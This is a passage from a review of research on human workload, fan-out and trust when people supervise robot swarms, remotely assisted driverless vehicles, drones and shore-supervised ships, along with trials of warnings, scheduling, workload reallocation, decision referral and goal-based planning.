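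Some of the estimated overload may have been stress, because heart rate and breathing contribute to the physical workload estimate and both rise with stress. On the 16th, the overall score was 61 at 10:43, during that day's longest overload, and 51 at 11:01. The cognitive, speech and auditory estimates were nearly the same at both times, but the physical estimate fell from 63 to 12. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the commander was not moving enough to be physically overloaded. At 10:43 the commander rated their own workload at 39 out of 100, the second-lowest rating of the shift.

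The estimated share of time in overload could therefore be too high because of stress or too low because the visual estimate was fixed. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33, compared with 47 for the software's estimates. The second commander accounted for 70 per cent of the overload estimates but recalled no overload that had affected their performance.

### Trust during the exercise

The first commander described being "red lined", or overloaded, when the software could not be trusted to choose robots for a tactic because it did not distinguish between real and simulated ones. People were working in the launch area, and accidentally launching a real drone could have injured someone, so the commander had to select simulated drones one at a time. This well-founded distrust increased the workload. The same commander also felt overloaded, and described "flying blind", when the robots' reported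 positions were at least half a minute out of date.

On the 18th, the two commanders worked together and divided their part of the town between them. The first reported a lower workload and trusted the second to look after the other area. The second reported a higher workload, partly because it was hard to tell who had caused events near the boundary. The second also ran the mission plan, so the work was not evenly divided, and only the first commander's workload was measured.

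These remarks do not show whether trust falls as workload rises, because Adams and colleagues did not collect trust ratings at different levels of workload. Their study also had no comparison group, such as commanders with 20 robots or commanders who controlled each robot individually. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week, so the results show what experts can do with a system they know well, but not how an ordinary operator would cope.

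The paper does not give mission scores that would show whether performance dropped during overload. The tags also removed one of the hardest parts of a real search, since software could recognise them without a person judging pictures. Adams and colleagues expect that more recognition errors, or live video, could increase the workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the robots often lost their connection.

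### Remote staff for driverless vehicles

Companies with driverless vehicles also employ people to help many robots, but the job is quite different from commanding a swarm. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff, complaining that many companies had not disclosed how many remote staff they employed or how many vehicles each person was responsible for (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, replied, as did May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

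The clearest staffing figures are for Waymo's taxis. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person.

In its letter to the senator, Waymo explains that these staff members answer requests from any car rather than watching particular ones. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request to someone trained to answer that kind of question. Some requests are only to check whether a car is clean or occupied, while others are for a path around an obstacle. The staff member usually answers within seconds and is then free to help another car. The car drives itself throughout and can reject the advice. Waymo also reports that cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers.

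Other companies use remote staff in similar ways. Motional's staff can approve a car's plan or suggest another route, such as changing lanes to get past a blocked pick-up area. Tesla's staff can also drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. While driving one car, they cannot help any others.

Remote staff do not have to track dozens of vehicles, which removes much of the load that laboratory operators faced. However, they have to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly each time a vehicle sends a help request. Operators who have been out of the loop face a similar problem, but for remote staff it occurs by design with every request.

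The arrangement also limits how much distrust can increase workload. A laboratory operator who distrusts a robot could check it more often, but Tesla's staff can connect to a car only when software assigns it to them. The letters do not report how much remote staff trust the vehicles, or whether their trust changes when they are busy.

Shifts are much longer than laboratory sessions. Aurora assigns its staff to 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo's staff can log out when they are tired, and the software stops sending them requests until they return. These policies are meant to limit fatigue, but the companies have not published results showing how well the policies work.

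### Why a fleet ratio is not a fan-out

Waymo's ratio does not mean that one person can handle 43 taxis. The fleet count includes cars that may be parked or charging, and the staff count includes senior people who deal with collisions and the police. The company may also keep more staff on duty than it usually needs. Fan-out, by contrast, depends on how often the robots need help and for how long.

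Even with a fixed ratio of 43 cars to one staff member, workload depends on how often the cars request help. Suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road and each request takes 30 seconds of a person's time. If each car sends one request an hour, an average of 25 of the 70 staff are busy. At one request every half hour, 50 are busy. At one every 20 minutes, the cars would need 75 people, so the queue would keep growing.

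Sharing the requests among a large group also reduces waiting. If each car calls at random about once every half hour and any of the 70 people can help any car, fewer than one request in a hundred has to wait. If each person looks after a fixed group of 43 cars, about two requests in three have to wait, although the staff are about equally busy. Waymo's system probably falls between these extremes, because some requests can go only to people with the right training.

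Staffing ratios set by regulators also don't measure how many vehicles an operator can supervise. According to Human Progress (2026), Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, but have since loosened the rule. The site attributes the requirement to concerns about road safety and taxi drivers' jobs. A regulator could therefore require far more operators than the vehicles need, or too few when conditions are difficult.

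### When many vehicles need help at once

The calculation above assumes that cars request help independently. If one event made 300 cars request help at once, and each request took 30 seconds to handle, 70 staff would reach the last cars after two minutes. If each request took five minutes, the last cars would wait 20 minutes.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused this kind of surge. Many traffic lights went dark, and some Waymo cars asked remote staff to confirm what to do at junctions. Waymo later said the spike in requests had created a backlog, and that delayed responses had contributed to congestion. This is direct evidence that queues can affect a working fleet's performance, but it does not show how the staff felt or whether the pressure affected their judgement.

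Zoox tries to prevent such queues. It says in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more people, transfer requests to another centre, or reduce demand by making fewer robotaxis available. It does not disclose how busy staff must be before it takes these steps.

In another incident, federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote staff member, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Markey's office asks whether the staff member had a US driving licence or was seeing outdated information, but does not suggest that they were overloaded. The incident shows that even a vehicle that can reject advice will not catch every human mistake.

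All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their vehicles receive help from remote staff. Waymo also declined to provide its internal ratios of staff to vehicles, though it published the totals for its fleet. The companies' letters do not give the longest queues, waiting times at busy periods, or the share of time staff spend on requests. Waymo's average response time of a few seconds could be accurate even if waits were long during an unusual event.

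The senator's office also compared the companies' average one-way network delays between vehicles and remote staff, which ranged from about 80 to 300 milliseconds. These figures do not include the time a vehicle spends waiting for someone to become free, so a limit on network delay would not have prevented the backlog in San Francisco.

The report found no federal standards for remote assistance. Senator Markey called for a federal investigation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced plans for a bill covering the location and qualifications of remote staff, network delays and reporting. Reporting requirements would be especially useful for studying workload if they included the number of requests and the wait time for each.

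### Rules for drones

Section 107.35 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's regulations prohibits one person from piloting more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. Most commercial drones also need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's line of sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, for drone flights beyond visual line of sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes a permit for lower-risk flights, such as package delivery, with limits on fleet size, aircraft weight and the population density of the area below. The fleet limit does not cap the number of drones per person, since a company could assign one person or twenty to the same fleet.

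The proposal would also change how companies divide responsibility. According to Drone U's *New FAA Regulations*, an operations supervisor would have final authority over the fleet's safety, while a flight coordinator would provide tactical oversight. These roles suit fleet supervision better than they suit operations with one pilot per drone.

The change had not taken effect by early December 2026. The FAA sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July without making its content public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on 3 December, with a deadline later that month (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

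Staffing figures for delivery drones are harder to find than those for robotaxis. In the Oregon State University article, Adams argues on cost grounds that large-scale delivery will require one person to be responsible for very many drones. The article does not give the ratios used by companies that already deliver by drone abroad. The OFFSET exercise makes one person supervising that many drones seem more plausible, but its commanders did not have to deal with customers, other air traffic or a full working day.

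### Ships supervised from shore

Public staffing ratios are also scarce for remotely operated ships, where the job varies even more. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes remote control, in which a person on shore controls the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which they intervene only when needed. Some supervisors follow the navigation and decide whether to take over, while others stay on standby until the ship signals for help.

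One person might be able to supervise several ships on standby, but a single ship that needs direct control could fully occupy them. The review finds that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when a supervisor must switch from watching to acting. A shore centre therefore needs enough people for the number of ships that might need control at the same time, for example when a storm affects several.

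## Trials of ways to lighten the load

Besides adding staff, designers can try to reduce each operator's work with warnings, schedules, shared workloads or mission-planning software. Trials of these remedies can help test whether load causes poor performance or low trust, provided that the remedy changes only the load.

Most remedies change something besides workload, so better results alone do not show that lower workload caused them. A warning about a faulty robot spares the operator from searching for it, but it would also speed up the repair for an operator under no strain. Planning software may lower the operator's workload and also make better plans than the operator would.

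### Warnings about faulty robots

*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) tested warnings on 22 people, mostly students, and analysed the results of 21. Participants watched three or six simulated robots follow back-and-forth routes across a map for two and a half minutes. Every five seconds, a randomly chosen robot began to drift off its route. If the participant did not redirect it within six seconds, it either stopped or returned on its own. In half of the sessions, an orange icon appeared beside the drifting robot's name in a list next to the map, while in the rest participants had to notice the drift on the map.

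Robots drifted at the same overall rate in the three-robot and six-robot fleets, so people with six had more robots to watch but no more faults to correct. Without warnings, people took an average of 1.2 s longer to correct a drifting robot in the larger fleet than in the smaller one. With warnings, the difference was 0.2 s and not significant. Warnings also cut the median number of stopped robots in the larger fleet from two to zero.

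Participants reported more mental load with six robots than with three, and less with warnings than without. Load and performance therefore changed together, as we would expect if load was hurting performance. But the warnings also showed people where to look, which would have saved time however busy they felt. With six robots, warnings added only about 172 points to a score that could reach 9,000, because a drifting robot still earned half its usual points.

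The warnings changed where people looked. More than half of the participants said that with warnings, they used the map mainly to redirect robots. One participant described losing sight of the other robots while going from one warning to the next. Bahodi and colleagues see this as a threat to situation awareness, although they did not test awareness directly.

Ignoring the map did no harm in this experiment, because every drifting robot triggered a warning. With a less reliable system, an operator who watched only the list would overlook any robot whose fault the software had missed. Researchers call such insufficient checking complacency. Some participants suggested showing the warnings on the map, which might encourage people to keep watching the whole fleet.

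Warnings can also use touch, which leaves the eyes free. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitoring ground and aerial vehicles reported better awareness with touch alerts, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual alerts alone. Their workload did not increase. However, the awareness scores were self-ratings from SART.

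### Choosing which robot comes next

When several robots need help at once, the operator still has to decide which to help first. Scheduling theory favours the quickest repair, so software might improve performance by showing the operator only the robot that is quickest to fix. This assumes that people can switch to whichever robot the software chooses without losing time or concentration. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested that assumption in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, which reports two experiments, each with data from 30 people who searched a simulated office building for victims.

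In the first experiment, each participant had six robots, and every repair was equally difficult, so the order of repairs should not have mattered. Participants did one 15-minute session without alarms, one with a panel that listed every faulty robot, and one with alarms for a single robot at a time, in order of failure. They took a total of 933 s to select faulty robots with the full list, 1,120 s with single alarms and 1,210 s without alarms. They also selected robots that had a victim in view significantly faster with the full list than with single alarms.

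People with the full list reacted faster, but the alarms did not significantly change NASA-TLX workload ratings or the number of victims found.

The second experiment used eight robots and four kinds of fault: a robot stuck against an obstacle, a delay of two to three seconds in the controls, a frozen camera, and a map that stopped showing the robot's position. Ten other people had tried the repairs beforehand, so the software could show the operator which robot was likely to be quickest to repair. The table compares this method with the full list and with single alarms shown in the order the robots failed.

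| Average result | Full list | Order of failure | Quickest repair first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| Wrong marks on the map | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim (apparently session totals) | 389 s | 583 s | 478 s |

People repaired slightly more robots with the full list than when they were shown the quickest repair first, although the second method should have allowed the most repairs. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people lose efficiency when they cannot choose their next task, and that a single alarm may interrupt an operator who was planning to do something else. A single alarm also gives no information about the rest of the fleet, so the operator has to work out the new robot's situation from scratch.

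A simpler possibility is that people picked the quick repairs themselves, since the full list briefly described each fault. The software would then have added little. The pretest may also have given misleading repair times, because its participants looked after only one robot and did not have to search for victims.

People with the full list missed the most victims. The researchers suggest that watching the list and choosing robots left less attention for the cameras. Robots also travelled about 10 per cent further with the full list than with alarms in order of failure, though the difference was not significant. They may therefore have passed more victims. Overall workload ratings were again similar, but people reported more frustration with the full list than with either kind of single alarm.

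Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, calculated a schedule for an entire mission. They used the maze task described earlier, scored as objects collected minus robots lost. In a first study with 16 people, many sent too many robots into the maze when they had eight. They could have matched their scores with six robots by leaving two idle, but only three people did something like this.

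The researchers used those sessions to build a simulation of how robots' situations changed during and between interactions, how long people took to choose a robot, and which robot they chose. They then changed only the choice of robot. For each minute of the mission, the software could rank four kinds of robot, such as those waiting for a destination and those ready to pick up an object. This gives 24 possible rankings per minute and about 110 billion combinations for the mission. A search program found a good combination, and the simulation predicted that people following it would score nearly three points more.

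Twelve new people then supervised eight robots in three ways. They chose robots themselves, chose with the recommended robots highlighted, or pressed a button that took them to the next recommended robot. Scores did not differ significantly. People rated their workload lowest when the software chose, but they spent about 1.6 s longer on each interaction than when they chose for themselves. Crandall and colleagues attribute the delay to people needing time to understand the situation of a robot they had not chosen. When the researchers added the longer interaction times to the simulation, its predictions agreed with the results.

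Making one fewer decision therefore lowered workload without improving performance. Workload may still have affected performance, since the delay could have cancelled out a benefit. With only 12 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference in scores.

These participants reacted differently to losing the choice than those in Pittsburgh did. Eight of the twelve liked automatic selection least, and eight liked the highlighted recommendations best. Many found automatic selection frustrating. Three-quarters did not think the recommendations were ideal or important, which may explain why they disliked having to follow them. Even so, several said the highlighting drew their attention to a robot they might have missed. Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should guide operators' attention without dictating it.

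### Moving work to a less busy partner

With two operators, software can move work from one to the other. In *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams*, Jo, Wang and colleagues (2023) had 16 pairs watch camera pictures from six small robots driving past a row of rooms. Participants clicked on any picture that showed an abnormal object, such as a skeleton. The pair gained one point for each correct click and lost three for each wrong one. The software could change how many cameras each partner watched, up to five.

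The software estimated each person's load in two ways. Participants rated it themselves on a five-point scale, and a neural network classified it as low, medium or high from wristband and headset sensors and a camera pointed at the face. The software then converted load S into expected performance with a bell-shaped version of the inverted U:

expected performance ∝ exp(−(S − μ)² / 2σ²).

Here μ is the load at which people perform best, and σ sets how quickly performance falls on either side of it. The software treated each extra camera as adding a fixed amount of load and searched for the division of cameras with the highest expected performance for the pair. It would move cameras from an operator above the best load to a partner below it. Performance alone could not guide this decision, because an operator who is doing badly may have too much to do or too little.

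Each pair tried eight arrangements, with three 100-second rounds in each. The average score was 372 when each partner always had three cameras, 376 when the software used only people's own ratings, 404 when it used only the sensors and 402 when it used both. The gain with sensors was about 8.5 per cent, but the evidence for a difference among these four arrangements was weak (p = 0.0995). Jo and colleagues counted it as significant because they had set a threshold of 0.10 for an exploratory study. None of their six comparisons between individual arrangements would be significant even at that threshold after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

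In the other four arrangements, the partners had to agree to changes. Pairs did best when the software used both kinds of estimate, scoring 3.7 per cent above average. But pairs who agreed on a division beforehand and kept to it scored 2.8 per cent above average without any sensors. They may have known enough about their own abilities to make most of the software's adjustments unnecessary.

Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the eight arrangements, so the possible gain in performance is poor evidence that relieving overload helps. The software may have moved cameras to people who were better at spotting objects, whether or not their partners were overloaded. The researchers could have checked this by moving cameras at random as often as the software did, but they compared the software with random allocation only in a simulation, which used the same assumptions about load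 and performance as the software.

People also rated their load and approved changes during 20-second breaks between rounds. In a real mission, those requests might interrupt a search. Interruptions can add to workload, so the approval step could burden operators more in practice than it did in this experiment.

### Referring fewer decisions to a busy person

Software can also make some decisions without the operator. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, studied software that sorts a batch of objects into two classes and refers the difficult ones to a person. Their referral rule accounts for the person making more mistakes as referrals increase.

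Suppose that software estimates the chance of a casualty in each of four drone pictures at 50, 30, 20 and 5 per cent. As in the researchers' experiment, missing a casualty loses 12 points and a false alarm loses 8. If p is the chance of a casualty, the expected loss is 12p for dismissing the picture and 8(1 − p) for reporting a casualty. The software chooses the option with the smaller expected loss. For the 50 per cent picture, dismissing has an expected loss of 6 points and reporting has one of 4, so the software reports a casualty.

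If the operator is equally likely to make either kind of mistake and has an error rate of e(w) when given w pictures to judge, the expected cost of referring a picture is e(w) × [12p + 8(1 − p)]. Subtracting this from the software's expected cost gives the saving from a referral, which the researchers call the referral index. For each possible number of referrals, the software adds up the largest savings, then chooses the number with the highest total.

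| Pictures referred | Operator's error rate | Saving on 50% picture | On 30% picture | On 20% picture | On 5% picture | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.00 | – | – | – | 3.00 |
| 2 | 15% | 2.50 | 2.22 | – | – | 4.72 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.20 | – | 3.00 |
| 4 | 35% | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.68 | −2.27 | −2.07 |

The software should refer only two pictures to the operator. The operator would judge the third slightly better than the software would, but the extra work would cause more mistakes on the first two. The full rule allows different rates for misses and false alarms and can add a fixed penalty for each referral.

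In the first of two experiments, Kaza and colleagues measured how people's errors depended on the number of referrals. Participants had two minutes to classify 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not, using a decision tree. The software guessed at random for any object they did not reach. A simple model, in which a person classifies up to ten objects at 12 s each and the software guesses the rest, gave error rates close to the measured ones. Most of the decline in accuracy may therefore have come from running out of time rather than from people thinking less clearly under pressure.

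The researchers discarded data from 10 of the 28 participants because those 10 had completed less than 55 per cent of the objects. This may have removed the people who coped worst with a heavy load. If so, a rule based on the remaining 18 would reflect that group too closely.

The second experiment compared two ways of choosing which objects from batches of 30 to refer to operators, with valid data from 14 people. One method always referred seven objects, chosen at random. The other used the rule and referred roughly six to eight on average. The penalty for mistakes was significantly lower with the rule (p < 0.001). Operators had about the same amount to do in both cases, so the benefit came mainly from sending them the right objects.

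The researchers' simulations support this interpretation. Referring a fixed number of well-chosen objects to the operator worked almost as well as varying the number from batch to batch. A fixed number may be better in practice because changes in workload can themselves be tiring. Neither method protects against mistakes the software makes with high confidence, because the operator never sees those objects.

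### Commanding through goals

A more ambitious remedy is to let the operator state goals and have software work out the steps. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, combine a language model with formal rules about the order of tasks. They write the rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen over time. For example,

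□(fire seen → ◇ fire response)

means that it is always the case (□) that if the robots see a fire, a response eventually (◇) follows. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a plan can satisfy this rule and still be too slow.

Software turns the rules into a diagram of the orders in which tasks may be done. The language model then breaks each task into steps, using a library of earlier plans and information about the robots and their surroundings. Another program assigns the steps to robots. The operator can correct what the robots have recognised, discuss a plan with the language model, reassign tasks or mark an area to explore. In one simulated gas fire, the plan required a metal mesh. When a drone had not found one after searching for two minutes, the system switched to a plan that used water.

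Chen and colleagues had 18 volunteers, three of them specialists, plan missions both manually and with the system. The non-specialists' average planning time fell from 101 s to 48 s. The average number of interventions across participants fell from 3.49 to 0.79, and the quality of plans improved.

Participants rated their workload 49 per cent lower on the NASA-TLX questionnaire when they used the system. The paper's abstract describes this as a fall in physiological stress, but its results section attributes the figure to the questionnaire. Measures based on heart rate and skin response fell by only about 11 per cent.

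The software did much of the planning for the volunteers, so these results do not show that they planned better because they were less busy. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving everyone the same finished plans and varying only how much other work they had.

In a separate test, removing human checks reduced the average plan-quality score from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks from 97.6 to 57.4. Specialists intervened more often than non-specialists (1.1 times compared with 0.3) and their plans scored higher, so a low number of interventions is not always a good sign. Chen and colleagues attribute the non-specialists' few interventions to their unfamiliarity with the work, but complacency could also produce a low count.

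Supervision still took effort when operators commanded robots through goals. In a demonstration with 40 simulated robots, one operator performed 140 operations on the interface in 11 minutes, about one every five seconds. In a trial with real hardware, three people supervised eight robots in a miniature industrial plant, and each person intervened an average of 16 times in ten minutes. Workload ratings were 56 per cent lower than with manual operation, but each person supervised only two or three robots.

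### Automation that responds to measured load

Automation can also adapt to the operator, taking over work only when they seem overloaded and giving some back when they have too little to do. This could reduce overload without leaving the operator uninvolved during quiet periods. *SAHRTA* (2020) tested two kinds of adaptation, separately and together: automating some of the operator's tasks and changing how the system interacted with the operator.

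In demanding periods, estimates of most kinds of workload were lower with adaptation. If these estimates also triggered the changes, they are weak evidence of relief, because the system could have reduced the signals it was tracking without making the job feel easier. The effects on performance were mixed. On one measure, combining both kinds of adaptation worked best when the load was low or normal but worst when people were overloaded. *SAHRTA* links the overload result to automating a tracking task. On another measure, overloaded people did best when the system automated tasks.

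*Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) argues that an adaptive system needs a separate estimate for each component of workload to choose a change that addresses the right kind of load. For example, the system might switch from written to spoken messages while the operator is studying a map.

More recent work has focused on estimating workload. *One size does not fit all* (2025) classifies workload from as little as 12 seconds of physiological data. It describes automation triggered by a workload threshold as theoretically possible, but does not test it. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) uses wearable sensors to predict the workload of people supervising a simulated aircraft as task density changes. The workload values it treats as correct come from a model of the tasks, so its predictions may detect a demanding situation better than they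 detect a person struggling with an easy one.

Software that misjudges an operator's workload might take interesting work away from someone who is comfortable or send more to someone who is already overloaded. The review *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* (2026) describes a simulator study of 14 experienced F-16 pilots. The pilots reported more mental effort as the mission went on, but measures of brain activity, heart rate and skin response explained only 2.2 per cent of the variation in their ratings. Some of the mismatch may come from the ratings themselves, but automation that relied on those signals would have tracked the pilots' reported effort poorly.

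Workload is even harder to estimate outside the laboratory. According to *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (2026), the quality of signals from wearable sensors still limits real-time assessment in the field. Stress may also have produced some of the apparent overload among the swarm commanders at Fort Campbell. Taking robots away from a stressed commander would not help if the stress came from a broken radio link.

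### Lighter loads and trust

The Pittsburgh experiments, the camera study and the referral study did not measure trust. Crandall and colleagues asked whether people accepted the software's recommendations, and Chen and colleagues asked about workload and usability, but neither group reported trust ratings. Bahodi and colleagues came closest to measuring trust, by asking participants how capable the robots seemed and interviewing them about relying on the robots' ability to recover.

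Participants rated the robots as more capable in the larger fleet, even though they reported more mental load. The warnings lowered that load but had no reported effect on how capable the robots seemed. These results count against the idea that trust simply falls when load rises and recovers when it drops, although seeing a robot as capable is only one part of trusting it.

A possible reason is that people judged the robots by how often each one failed, rather than by how many failures they had to deal with. The experiment kept the total number of faults the same, so each robot drifted about half as often in a fleet of six as in a fleet of three. One participant noticed that robots in the smaller fleet went wrong more often.

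Slow reactions may also have improved people's opinion of the robots. With six robots and no warnings, a median of 18 per cent of recoveries happened without the participant's help, compared with none in the other conditions. The busiest operators thus had more chances to see the robots cope alone. One participant said that drifting robots "sometimes went back themselves, which made me trust them more". If the robots had always stopped instead, participants who reacted just as slowly would have seen more failures.

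Most participants still preferred to correct a drifting robot themselves, because they could not tell whether it would recover. Some became wary of robots that had drifted more than once, and one wanted to shut such a robot down, even if that meant losing points, to avoid giving it more attention.
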